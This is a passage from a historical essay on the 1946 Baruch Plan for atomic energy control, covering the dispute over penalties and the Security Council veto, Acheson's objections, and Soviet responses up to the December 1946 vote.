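In May Baruch's group met Acheson's committee and the consultants to discuss the proposal the United States would make. The committee's members were Acheson, Groves, Conant, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Baruch's side wanted the treaty to impose sanctions on violators. The committee and the consultants unanimously opposed this. Wu writes that they apparently did not think sanctions were workable in the political circumstances of the time. They objected to the sanctions themselves, and the veto was relevant only because it could be used to block sanctions.

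The two sides had fairly similar views of what the consultants' plan could do. Baruch's associates complained that it was merely a warning device and did not guarantee control of the destructive uses of atomic energy. Lilienthal granted that it was only a warning device, but he, Acheson and others replied that absolute security was unattainable. In its published form, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had promised "a great measure of security against surprise attack". The word "surprise" is important because the consultants were offering time to respond to an attack in preparation, and did not claim that they could prevent it.

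Baruch thought a warning was too little to offer a country that was being asked to give up its bombs, and he wanted the American people to know this. His wish to be frank with them is the most attractive part of his case. A citizen who read that an international authority would control every dangerous plant in the world could easily have assumed that the danger was over, while in private the consultants expected a violation to lead to war. But Baruch could have been frank about the warning's limits without demanding a penalty clause, and those limits did not show that such a clause would make anyone safer. Acheson's side thought it would not. As late as the autumn, according to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson was insisting on a clear distinction between enforcement and inspection.

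The consultants had not planned for an international stock of atomic bombs to use against violators, though Baruch's delegation was still debating the idea in August. Their estimate of the warning time depended on having no such stock, because a government that seized a plant would still have to make its bombs. If the Authority or the United Nations had kept finished bombs in several countries, a government could have seized those, and there might have been no warning.

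### From penalties to the veto

After the meeting Baruch kept pressing Byrnes for a policy that included penalties, which he regarded as indispensable. He knew that this might bring the United States "athwart of the veto power", a phrase Wu quotes from historians of the American atomic programme. He reasoned that a penalty might have to mean war to matter to a great power, which could tolerate anything less. The Security Council would have to authorise any war waged by the United Nations. Nearly everyone in Washington thought the state most likely to violate the agreement was the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and the Soviet veto would protect either.

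Baruch's argument depends on whether an agreement needs penalties. If it does, the rest follows, at least for anyone who wants the United Nations to impose them. Baruch could point to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. The pact contained no penalties, and within four years Japan, one of the signatories, had conquered Manchuria. Yet the League of Nations did have a penalty clause, which required members to cut off trade with an aggressor. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, they applied part of it, left out oil, and dropped the sanctions the next summer after Italy had won. The record between the wars shows that promises alone did little to prevent aggression, but not that adding penalties made them much more effective.

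Baruch also thought it a mistake to expect the horror of the bomb to restrain people. In his speech of 14 June he said that the terror created by weapons "has never stopped men from employing them". Poison gas was an exception in the war that had just ended. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks but did not use them against one another in battle, largely because each expected retaliation in kind. This is evidence that fear of punishment can work, but that punishment would have come directly from the enemy, without requiring a vote.

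### The refusal of general disarmament

Wu doubts that these arguments fully explain why Baruch was so adamant, and looks for another motive in an idea Baruch had failed to get accepted. Soon after his appointment, Baruch suggested to Byrnes that the Commission's negotiations might seek the abolition of all weapons. Hancock and Eberstadt supported him. Byrnes said it would be "a serious mistake" to bring other weapons into the assignment. Baruch answered that atomic energy was "a problem of the hearts of men" and that no plan so far proposed gave any guarantee, which he believed only total disarmament could provide. Byrnes was unmoved, and when news of the idea got out, a member of the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy told Baruch to "stick to his knitting".

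Wu suggests that Baruch may have turned to sanctions partly to make up for losing the chance to negotiate a grander treaty. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that if a treaty on one weapon offered no guarantee, and Byrnes would not allow a treaty on all of them, the narrower treaty needed another way to hold governments to it, and punishment was the obvious choice. In any case, Baruch's interest in a broader settlement seems to have overlapped with the interest in sanctions. Hancock was worrying about enforcement on 5 April, and on 24 May Baruch was still asking American commanders how war itself could be outlawed.

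Wu also suggests that the Soviet Union's frequent vetoes in the first months of the United Nations had convinced Americans that it would use the veto to escape punishment. The chronology does not support this very well. When Baruch spoke on 14 June, the Soviet Union had cast only one veto, in February, on a resolution about foreign troops in Syria and Lebanon. The series of vetoes that made it notorious began on 18 June with the Spanish case. American officials had other reasons for mistrust that spring. The Soviet government had kept troops in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and Gromyko had walked out of the Council when it took up the matter. American officials were probably predicting how the Soviet Union would use the veto more than reacting to its record.

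### What the commanders told him

Baruch wrote to seven senior officers on 24 May. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations, doubted that sanctions would be effective or that other governments would accept them. But General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army Air Forces, supported the idea.

Admiral William Leahy, the President's military chief of staff, came closest to Baruch's position. Leahy wanted the United Nations to outlaw the use of atomic bombs, except when a majority of the Security Council authorised it in retaliation for an unlawful atomic attack. He recognised that this meant repealing the veto "on this one particular problem" and expected agreement to be difficult. He thought fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply, and that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate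 if they were practically certain of retaliation in kind. He knew of no short cut to eliminating war in general, which he called an intermittent disease of the human animal.

Leahy's support was narrower than it looks. He described atomic retaliation for the use of a bomb, whereas Baruch's five offences also included much lesser acts, such as seizing a plant or interfering with the Authority's work. Later in the letter, Leahy said that a majority of the Council must have the power to impose "automatic and certain punishment" for breaking the treaty. But a punishment that depends on a vote is not automatic, even without a veto, because the majority may decide against it. Retaliation in kind also required someone to keep atomic bombs, and he did not specify who. He also advised the United States to accept no limit on its own production until the Allied nations had ratified peace treaties with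 their former enemies and tests had shown that inspection and control of manufacture worked.

These replies had no influence on the decision. Baruch had asked the military whether a threat to punish a great power would work, and two of the country's most senior commanders doubted it, but he had stopped waiting for an answer by the time they replied. The documents in the State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* are in date order, and the replies from Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower come after a memorandum that Truman sent to Baruch on 7 June. Wu also concludes that the officers' opinions played no part in the discussions that determined policy.

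### Truman's approval

In May, Baruch was still arguing with Byrnes about penalties, although Time magazine reported that policy-makers had already given him a clear directive. Baruch took the question to Truman, who approved both the penalties and the rule that no veto could block them.

Wu records the approval without giving Truman's reasons. Truman shared Baruch's caution about disarming first. In July he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. That concern was a reason to demand reliable safeguards, and it could easily have led to a demand for reliable punishment, although Truman did not mention punishment in that sentence. Time reported a growing belief among officials in Washington that the bomb was one of the restraints on Soviet power politics. Because the Army was shrinking so fast, they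 would naturally have wanted something firm in exchange for giving up the bomb.

Baruch's position must also have helped. The administration had appointed him because the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, trusted him. If Truman had overruled him on the one point he considered indispensable, a week before the Commission opened, he might well have resigned, destroying the confidence he had been appointed to provide. Acheson, Lilienthal and the others had no comparable leverage over Truman, because they had finished their work and declined to go on. This suggests that Truman would have needed a strong reason to refuse the clauses, though it doesn't prove that he approved them reluctantly.

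On 12 June Baruch briefed the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members appeared to welcome the plan. Although the administration had wanted a veto over the use of force in 1945 largely with Congress in mind, senators could assume that the United States would never be the one punished. Apart from the five permanent members, the Council in 1946 consisted of Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland, and only Poland could be relied on to vote with the Soviet Union. With that membership, the United States would have had little trouble finding the four other members it needed to block a resolution, so it would have lost very little by giving up the veto.

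Six days after Baruch's speech, a reporter at a news conference asked Truman about the Soviet counter-proposal (Truman Library, 1946). Truman answered that he endorsed Baruch's statement. The reporter began to ask whether that included the veto provisions, which he seemed to have the wrong way round, but Truman interrupted to say that it did, "including all the provisions which are in it."

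## Why did Acheson, Lilienthal and others think the clauses would wreck the plan?

The men who had designed the Authority lost the argument over penalties in May but did not change their minds. On 2 November 1946 Acheson, still Under Secretary of State, spent three hours explaining his views to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. Ross's memorandum of the conversation is the best contemporary record of why a senior American official thought Baruch had made a mistake.

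Acheson disagreed with Baruch about what a penalty clause could achieve; he was not objecting out of sympathy for the Soviet Union. He told Ross that the Russians were using the United Nations for their own purposes and did not share its basic spirit. He wanted the United States to keep trying patiently to reach an accommodation with them, but to be ready, if that failed, to "lick the hell out of them in 10 or 15 years".

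He may not have used the same arguments in May. By November he had watched five months of fruitless negotiation, which probably sharpened his opinion.

### No sheriff

Acheson objected first that no sanction is automatic, though people kept asserting that a violator must face one. No marshal or sheriff, he said, stood ready to enforce a treaty on a government. He compared the situation to that of the American states, and said that no federal authority could step into a dispute between them.

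This was too strong as a statement of American law. The Supreme Court hears suits between states, as Acheson knew, having clerked there. But the Court has no troops, and when the federal government did use force against a group of states in 1861, the result was a civil war. The comparison still supports his main point.

Acheson also rejected some people's suggestion that atomic control could be modeled on control of the opium trade. A government can readily punish opium traffickers because they are individuals, but the violators of an atomic treaty would be states, and he doubted that states would police themselves.

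The best reply to Acheson's objection is that "automatic" can mean a more modest measure, such as a trade penalty that needs no further vote. If every member had already passed a law cutting off trade with a violator, customs officers could apply it without new instructions, and a reluctant government would have to decide to stop them. This would have met part of his objection to economic penalties but done little to make military action automatic, because no government goes to war by standing order. The Soviet Union also traded so little with the West in 1946 that an embargo would not have hurt it much.

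### Two blocs and a war

Acheson then supposed that the nations had reduced their forces to a low level under a treaty with strong popular support, which obliged all of them to act against a violator. He said the possible aggressor in every American's mind was the Soviet Union, not a small power. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, he expected the world to divide almost at once. Eastern Europe, India and probably China would fall under Soviet domination, and Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America under American domination. He thought the two sides would be roughly equal and there would be war.

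He told Ross that the United States already faced that situation without a treaty, so "the talk of enforcement is really paper talk". He thought enforcement depended on whether governments would act, and that the forces envisaged in the Charter would be no good against a major power. But he said the United States should by all means have a treaty if one would help a little.

Acheson was partly wrong about how countries would align, since India joined neither bloc. But his argument required only a violator with enough strength and allies to turn punishment into a general war, and the Soviet Union had both for the next forty years.

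A more serious weakness is that Acheson assumed the same line-up whatever the Soviet government had done and whatever the treaty provided. Baruch's staff believed that a coalition would be easier to bring together without a veto. The journalist Joseph Harsch heard this argument when he asked an unnamed man near the top of American diplomacy what the veto had to do with atomic energy, but the man himself was not convinced by it. According to Harsch's account in *Atomic Power* (1947), the man said that everyone had in mind a big country building a secret bomb plant. War would begin as soon as inspectors found the plant, because the other powers would have to assume that the builder would attack once it knew of the discovery. They would have no time to mobilise a coalition. The fighting would have begun before the Council met, and the violator's delegate would probably not be in the room.

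Harsch's informant still saw some use in removing the veto. An absent great power could not vote no, but its absence would leave the decision without the unanimity the Charter formally required. Under majority rule, the Council could approve what the other powers had done, making it an action of the world organisation and not just of a group of states defending themselves. He said that if the United States could get a real Authority, he would think it good to get rid of the veto but would not worry about it much.

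He was describing a secret plant, where there might be only days of warning. The consultants' estimate of a year applied to the open seizure of one of the Authority's plants. A year might be long enough to assemble a coalition, and a Council vote condemning the seizure might have influenced governments that had not yet chosen a side. Acheson's prediction that they would all line up at once is less likely to hold in that case.

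### Attention drawn away from the Authority

Acheson expected safety to come from the way the Authority worked. Like the consultants, he had no faith in ordinary inspection, which he told Ross would reveal nothing until it was too late. He wanted international staff to operate all three steps of the industry: mining, the production of bomb material and its use. He thought controlling only one or two of them was worthless. Foreigners would then work as operators in each country's plants and inspect them in the course of their jobs. Every nation's best scientists would be busy with peaceful work and so unavailable for weapons. He speculated that joint research in immunology might do something similar for germ warfare.

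Punishment mattered only if all this failed, and Acheson thought the dispute about it was using up the time the negotiators needed to agree on the Authority. He had hinted at this in a recent speech, saying that you do not solve a difficult problem by turning to an insoluble one. He told Ross that Baruch's emphasis on enforcement had got the United States into the insoluble problem.

He had heard similar advice within weeks of Baruch's speech. Doyle (1946), an assistant to Benjamin Cohen, the State Department's counsellor, wrote to him that the talks should keep strictly to the functions of an international authority. Doyle thought it unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now". He objected to the timing and did not argue that enforcement would never need discussion.

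Some evidence suggests that the veto crowded out other questions. Harsch's informant said in January 1947 that the delegates had talked about the veto so much that no one had found out whether agreement on an Authority was in sight. The Russians had accepted controls and inspection in principle. Some people thought the Russians meant an independent Authority, others thought they wanted a system directly under the Security Council, and after half a year of debate the Americans still did not know which view was right.

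Acheson's remedy was more technical work. The Commission's scientists had recently reported on whether control was feasible, and he wanted a committee to use their report to study what control, or the lack of it, would mean at each of the three steps. He thought this might take thirty to ninety days and would give a scientific basis for judging whether the two sides could be reconciled.

It is doubtful that this would have worked. Wu argues that the negotiations failed partly because of heavy reliance on technical findings. She writes that the consultants and the Commission's scientists had disclaimed responsibility for the politics, while the diplomats looked to the technical facts for a firm basis for settling political differences. She also found that Acheson's committee and the consultants had said very little in their deliberations about what the Soviet Union could accept, so they were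 not well placed to complain that Baruch had neglected the point. Acheson's own assistant, Herbert Marks, came in during the conversation with Ross and argued strongly that the Soviet government was unwilling to accept international control with adequate safeguards. Marks supported Baruch's wish to force a vote. If he was right about the Soviet government, the argument over punishment wasted several months but did not prevent a treaty.

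### A breach of the bargain made at Yalta

An objection to changing the voting rule had been written before Truman appointed Baruch. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a collection by Yale scholars that was circulating in draft by 15 February, considered how the bomb would affect military policy and relations between the great powers. William Fox wrote the chapter on control.

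Fox argued in *International Control of Atomic Weapons* that the control of atomic energy could not be separated from Soviet-American relations. The great powers had based those relations on the principle that none of them could be outvoted on a matter of security. A control scheme therefore had to strengthen that principle, and one that required ending the Yalta voting procedure had no chance of general acceptance. He added that no great state would simply trust the United States' assurances that it would use its bombs only against an aggressor, least of all while it decided what counted as aggression.

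Fox could not have been answering Baruch, so his argument is free of the personal resentments that influenced some later criticism. He was also making a prediction, and the Soviet government's reaction that summer was consistent with it. Percy Corbett, who wrote the book's chapter on international organisation, discussed whether the great powers might avoid the question of the Council's voting rules by putting control in an agency outside the United Nations. But that agency would still have needed someone to act against a great power.

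Acheson also argued that government depends on consent. He told Ross that a government works only when about 95 per cent of the people accept it and fails when 20 per cent refuse to go along, though the percentages were only illustrative. His examples were American strikes and British rule in Ireland, Palestine and India. By the same reasoning, a majority in the United Nations could outvote the Soviet Union on atomic punishment without making it any more willing to submit.

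Bechhoefer later put the objection more strongly. According to Wu, he thought the proposal signaled to the Soviet government that the United States had decided to attack the basis of the postwar settlement. The best reply, made in the American memorandum of July, is that the exception was voluntary and limited to atomic energy. That is legally sound, but it could do little to reassure a government that expected to be in the minority on the Council for the foreseeable future.

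### Moscow as the expected criminal

The five offences applied equally to every country, but Acheson said Americans were thinking of only one country. In his memoir, *Present at the Creation* (1969), he wrote that Moscow could read "swift and sure punishment" only as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance supporting an American threat of war, because only the United States could conceivably punish the Soviet Union.

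He wrote that more than twenty years later, with the Cold War in between, and he had not put it that way to Ross in November 1946. But Eberstadt, one of Baruch's own associates, had a similar worry at the time. According to the State Department's notes of the August meeting with the military, he opposed even considering an alternative to the American plan because many people would conclude that the United States had deliberately made an unacceptable proposal and was really after "an atomic alliance against Russia".

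Lilienthal feared Soviet suspicion before there was any penalty clause. In his journals, published in 1964, he recorded feeling sick at the news of Baruch's appointment in March. He had wanted a negotiator the Russians would not suspect of merely trying to put them in a hole. In July he recorded a forecast by Oppenheimer, who expected the Commission to send the Council a report with ten members in favour and two against. The Soviet Union would then veto it, and Americans would take the veto as proof of warlike intentions. This was close to what happened in December, although the two members abstained instead of voting against. Because Lilienthal distrusted Baruch from the start, it is hard to separate his objection to the clauses from his objection to the man when using the journals as evidence.

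The best-known public critic was Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former Vice President. On 23 July he wrote Truman a letter urging him to allay any reasonable Russian grounds for fear. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the atomic bomb and they did not, and if Russia had bombers and air bases within reach of their coasts. He mentioned the veto only briefly. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Wallace Again* (1946), he called the question irrelevant to atomic energy and said it "should never have been raised". He cared much more about the timetable, and wanted a treaty that set out a definite sequence for establishing control.

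Wallace's department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed about to leak, and Truman demanded his resignation two days later. Baruch took offence at the letter's account of his plan, and at a news conference on 2 October he accused Wallace of causing "confusion and division among our people" by not correcting his errors, as The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported. Wallace replied that Baruch's stern and inflexible attitude had created the impasse, according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

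The quarrel cannot have helped anyone else who wanted to raise the veto issue. Wallace wanted a general change of policy towards the Soviet Union, and an official who repeated his remark about the veto risked seeming to support that change too. Acheson disagreed with Wallace about Soviet intentions but agreed that the veto was a distraction. He gave his reasons mostly in private, so the American public heard this objection mainly from Wallace, whom Truman had just dismissed.

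### Refusal "for the wrong reason"

Bechhoefer, writing after the negotiations ended, thought Baruch's position on the veto had allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". He meant that the Soviet delegates could defend the unity of the great powers, a principle the United States had itself endorsed, without having to say whether they would let an international body run their mines and reactors.

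Some Americans, including Oppenheimer, saw the plan partly as a test of whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. Rejecting the Authority would have been fairly clear evidence that they were not. Their refusal to give up the veto showed very little, because a government willing to accept the Authority might also have refused.

Bechhoefer gives an example from 1947 of the harm the dispute did. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment under which the control body would follow its own rules and take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". If the Americans had asked which cases those were, the discussion would have moved from the Council's veto to the powers of the control commission, a much less sensitive subject. Bechhoefer thought they missed the chance because Baruch would accept nothing less than his original proposal. But Baruch had resigned in early January, before the Soviet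 Union offered the amendment, so his successors must share the blame.

Even without the demand to waive the veto, the Soviet Union might have refused the plan. It had as much reason to dislike foreigners running its plants as to dislike losing the veto, and it might have objected openly on that ground. The plan would then have failed anyway, but other governments would have seen more clearly why.

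Acheson told Ross that he doubted Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and that he had definite information that the British did not agree with Baruch's position. Cohen added that even countries that did agree might not want to vote against the Russians on such an important issue. In December Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility. When Baruch pressed for an immediate decision, only Australia and Brazil still supported him. Time considered the American plan itself sound and sensible, but said that Baruch treated any suggested change as sacrilege, and that his harping on punishment did nothing to improve an atmosphere in which the Russians already had some slight ground for complaining of atomic blackmail.

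Baruch got his ten votes at the end of the month, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Time's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1947), an article on his resignation, called him "enormously effective" but noted that the Security Council still had to face the veto question. Acheson had underestimated Baruch's ability to hold a majority together, but a majority was not much use for a treaty that needed the Soviet Union's signature.

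### If the clause was empty, why would Moscow refuse it?

In his memoir, Acheson wrote that Baruch's words about punishment added nothing to a treaty and were almost certain to wreck any chance of Russian acceptance. The critics' case has an obvious difficulty here, because if the clause would have changed nothing, the Soviet government could have signed it without giving anything up.

One reason is that the clause would have mattered less to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The United States would have decided for its own reasons whether to fight, so the Council's approval was only a useful extra, as Harsch's informant said. The Soviet Union would have been the target. Neutral governments would have found it harder to condemn an American attack that had the Council's authority, and some might have joined an embargo or lent bases they would otherwise have withheld.

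The clause could also have harmed a Soviet government that meant to keep the treaty. Without the veto, a majority of the Council would have decided whether an offence had taken place. That majority might have ruled that a dispute over where the Authority's geologists could travel was wilful interference. A government that expected its opponents to judge it had reason to keep its veto even if it never intended to build a bomb.

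The demand also made agreement harder to negotiate. To accept it, the Soviet Union would have had to give way in public on a right it had fought for at Yalta and San Francisco, with no assurance that the United States would not ask for further exceptions later. It would have had to make this concession at once, whether or not anyone broke the treaty.

Acheson could consistently hold that the clause would not make a great power easier to coerce and that demanding it would make a treaty harder to get, but he could not also claim that it added nothing. It would have given a war or an embargo some added legitimacy. Baruch's supporters could reasonably value that, but they then had to accept that the Soviet Union was being asked to give up something real.

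Refusing to give up the veto was weak evidence that a government planned to cheat, though a defender of Baruch might say that only such a government would refuse to be punished for cheating. The United States had also wanted the veto for itself in 1945, and few people outside the Soviet Union would take that as evidence that it was planning aggression. Great powers refuse to submit to the judgment of others for many reasons.

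### The case for writing punishment into the treaty

Baruch's strongest defence was that a treaty with no provisions for violations would mislead the people it was supposed to protect. He said in his speech that punishment "lies at the very heart of our present security system", in a passage that the Australian foreign minister sent home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946).

Acheson was equally concerned about misleading the public, but he thought the clause itself would mislead them. "Let's not kid the American people along," he told Ross. Citizens who read that punishment would be swift and sure might well believe that someone had arranged to carry it out, and no one had. Acheson had the stronger argument on this point. The honest course would have been to say publicly that a serious violation by a great power would probably mean war, and that each government would have to decide whether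 to fight.

Time also argued that Baruch's talk of punishment was unrealistic because a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably be immoral enough to refuse punishment, whatever it had promised. But punishment does not require the offender's consent. Laws against burglary work because the police are stronger than burglars. Time's objection therefore depends on Acheson's point that no one had that kind of superiority over the Soviet Union.

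Acheson's critics could fairly ask what he would have relied on instead of a promise to punish violators. He said the main question was whether governments would act. Hancock had asked the same question in April, when he doubted that Americans would go to war over a warning. Both men feared that governments would hesitate when the time came. Hancock's side concluded that governments should therefore bind themselves in advance, while Acheson thought an earlier promise would not hold governments that hesitated. A promise does make hesitation more embarrassing, and leaders sometimes fight to protect their reputation for keeping their word. But a promise has the least effect when keeping it means a war with another great power, and that was the case Baruch most needed to cover.

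Baruch has had later defenders. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who gave the plan a chapter in *Best of Intentions* (2001), has long argued that nuclear inspections are of little use unless governments also settle how they will respond to a violation. He favours standard penalties for any violator, friend or enemy, so that governments do not have to bargain over each case after it has begun. This is more practical than Baruch's proposal when stronger powers can put pressure on the violator, but it does not solve Acheson's problem of a violator that is itself one of the strongest powers.

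Acheson told Ross that the United States "obviously must set up an enforcement system" but should not rely on it too heavily. He did not describe the system. He said Baruch's staff were looking for a way out through Article 51, by treating self-defence as an obligation as well as a right, but he thought this not very important. He also said that Swope, one of Baruch's closest associates, was sick of sanctions and the veto and would like to get away from the subject. This account of Swope's view is second-hand, and Baruch himself showed no sign of wanting to retreat.

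Acheson did not try to stop him either. By the end of the conversation Acheson, Cohen and Marks had more or less agreed that Baruch should have his vote, as long as it took stock of progress and did not close the negotiations. Six days later Acheson met Hancock and Franklin Lindsay, a member of Baruch's staff. Lindsay noted that Acheson agreed to begin with the fundamentals of control instead of the easy questions, and wanted the Commission's report to be interim. Hancock and Lindsay suggested setting out the American and Soviet positions side by side in one document that every member could accept. They thought the Russians might find it easier to change their minds later if they did not have to reject the American plan in public first.

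## How did the Soviet Union and others respond, and did the veto demand sink the plan?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946, five days after the speech. He proposed a treaty under which every party would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and destroy any existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed first and negotiated the means of control afterwards. Gromyko also said that attempts to undermine the unanimity of the Security Council's permanent members were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations.

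### Gromyko's two refusals

Gromyko was much readier to discuss the veto than the Authority. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the talks collapsed in 1948, the sociologist Edward Shils infers that Soviet officials had not carefully studied even the published Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In June Gromyko said nothing about international ownership or management, which made the first month rather hopeful. His own proposal called for a system of sanctions against the unlawful use of atomic energy, and it seemed possible that the Americans would drop the more offensive parts of the veto demand if the Soviet Union accepted the main elements of the Authority.

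The Soviet Union was reluctant to strengthen the Security Council even before Baruch's speech. In April 1946, officials were working out what armed forces members should put at the Council's disposal. Stalin (1946), in *Stalin telegram to Molotov*, called this a serious and risky issue. He saw no Soviet interest in giving the Council extensive rights over such forces, because it was not yet clear whom the Council would use them against. He had these doubts even though the Soviet Union could veto any use of the forces. Seven weeks later, Baruch proposed removing the veto in the cases where Americans most expected the Soviet Union to be the offender.

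The French, Dutch and Australian delegates expected trouble and tried to move the talks to technical subjects. But the third American memorandum, on 12 July, spelled out the limits on the veto more explicitly than before and kept the subject at the centre of the discussion. On 24 July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in separate parts". According to *Russia Rejects Plan*, a press report of the session, he specifically refused both the Authority and the exclusion of the veto. He had opposed excluding the veto since June, but his refusal of the Authority was new.

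He also said that each state should punish violations committed on its own territory, which would have made the Soviet government the judge of its own conduct. A week later, on 31 July, he told a committee of the Commission that it was a misinterpretation to suppose that the Soviet Union favoured only national action. He said the Security Council should act internationally and impose sanctions if necessary. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. In the same speech, as the Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) reported it, he complained that no country had the right to insist on its own plan as a condition of any treaty.

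From August, both governments accepted that the Security Council should punish violators, but they disagreed about whether it should be able to do so when the violator was a permanent member or an ally of one.

### The veto under attack in the General Assembly

Other governments criticized the veto that autumn for reasons unconnected with the bomb. *The United Nations* (1947), the New Zealand delegation's report to its parliament on the session, describes proposals from Cuba and Australia. Cuba wanted a conference to revise the Charter. Australia wanted the Assembly to ask the permanent members not to use the veto except in cases under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that covers sanctions and force. The Australian proposal would therefore have left the veto in place for the cases where Baruch wanted to remove it.

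In the Assembly, the Americans denounced Soviet use of the veto but voted against every effort to abolish it by amendment. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines told the UN General Assembly (1946) in December that this confused his delegation. A Soviet official could have concluded that Washington wanted to keep its own veto and objected only to Moscow's.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation in New York. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, told Stalin that he would speak mainly about the veto, the atomic bomb and arms reduction, as they had discussed. He gave the speech on 29 October. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), he dismissed the "hubbub" over the "so-called veto" as a way of diverting attention from the UN's real failings. He said that the League of Nations had been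 ineffective because it required all its members to agree, which let any interested member block a decision.

Molotov criticised the League's unanimity rule because an interested member could block a decision, and he defended the Charter for requiring unanimity among only the five permanent members. But Baruch found the same fault in the Charter, since a permanent member that had seized a plutonium plant could block action against itself. A consistent defender of Molotov's position would have to argue that nobody can coerce a great power without a world war, so it is dangerous to have a rule that treats great powers like other states. Acheson was making a similar argument to Ross that same week.

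In private, Soviet leaders worried about appearing to oppose international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, told Molotov that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* reported on 7 November that the American press was attacking the Soviet disarmament proposal because it contained nothing about international control. He suggested adding permanent control, with special inspection bodies, "in the system of the Security Council".

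Two days later Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed, and even thought it might be more advantageous to take over the American text on inspection, attach it to the Soviet proposal and call the result a joint one. He wrote that control of an atomic ban could and should be constant, whereas control of ordinary arms reductions should end once the reductions had taken place. Both men were prepared to offer inspection in some form, but not to give up the veto. Stalin wanted speeches to stress that the Soviet Union had never misused it. When the British foreign secretary, Bevin, wrote to propose a more liberal practice, Molotov (1946), in *Molotov telegram to Stalin*, told Stalin that the interests of the United Nations required an end to the whole "campaign against the veto".

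### Molotov gives up the veto over inspection

For a few weeks it was unclear how far the Soviet claim to a veto extended. Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, insisted on a veto over the inspectors' daily activities, according to Time's *Veto?*, which described the demand as more political than practical. Under such a rule, a permanent member could have blocked inspections of its own factories.

Molotov reversed this on 4 December, telling the Assembly's political committee that there had been an obvious misunderstanding. He said the permanent members would have to agree in the Council on setting up the control commissions and on their rules, but after that the principle of unanimity had "no relevance to the work of control", and any attempt to prevent an inspection would violate the Council's decision. N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Seeking Unanimity* records that Sir Hartley Shawcross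 of Britain welcomed an important concession and that Paul Hasluck of Australia thought it opened the way to immediate action. Time wrote that some observers called it the brightest day in the history of the United Nations.

The concession was real, but it left the veto in force at the beginning and end of the process. The veto at the beginning made little difference to the other governments, because they could not have made a treaty without Soviet consent anyway. It mattered a great deal at the end, because if the Soviet government breached a Council decision by turning inspectors away, it could veto the Council's response.

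The Assembly's disarmament resolution of 14 December, which both governments supported, did not settle the veto question. It placed the future control system "within the framework of the Security Council", but provided that the special organs running the system would take their powers from the treaties that set them up. The first provision suited Molotov and the second suited the Americans, and each side later quoted the one it preferred.

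### Attempts to soften the clause

Baruch was meanwhile pressing for a decision. On 5 December he submitted findings and recommendations to the Commission and asked it to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Shils thinks he feared that the Assembly's general disarmament talks would absorb the atomic negotiations and extend to the American stockpile. The other Western delegates accepted the deadline without enthusiasm and were even less happy with his firmness on the veto.

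General Andrew McNaughton of Canada gave the most direct reason for the Commission to be careful in its phrasing. If the Council ever had to apply military sanctions to a great power, he said, there would be "a condition of absolute war", whether that power resisted with troops or with a vote. Quo, the Chinese delegate, promised to vote for Baruch's resolutions if a vote was held but thought a unanimous decision might be preferable. Their objections concerned tactics and wording, and none of the Western delegates argued that a violator should be protected.

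Baruch tried one compromise. There would be no veto over violations specified in the treaty, since everyone would already have agreed on them, but the Council would deal with unforeseen violations under its usual rule, which allowed a veto. The French and Canadian delegates were understandably unimpressed, since the violations everyone was worried about were all in the first group. Other delegates looked for wording that would have the same effect as a ban on the veto without using the word "veto". Baruch's remark on 27 December that only would-be violators wanted a veto cannot have helped them, and Gromyko called such statements "light-minded".

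The working committee approved the rest of the report and left the veto clause to the full Commission. The final clause provided that "there shall be no legal right, by veto or otherwise, whereby a wilful violator" could escape the consequences of breaking the treaty. Hasluck later restated it almost word for word in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947). His restatement included the condition that the rule would apply once the treaty had defined the crimes and the parties had agreed on the measures of enforcement and punishment. It also included a companion rule that denied every government a veto over the control agency's work, or any other power to obstruct inspection.

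The companion rule required little more than Molotov had conceded on 4 December. The condition about prior agreement was also more generous than it sounded, because the Soviet Union would have helped write the list of crimes and penalties and could have refused to sign a treaty containing any penalty it disliked. By signing, it would have given up the power to block a punishment it had already accepted. It still had reason to worry about who would decide whether a violation had occurred and whether it was wilful, because it expected to lose every vote on that question.

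### The vote of 30 December 1946

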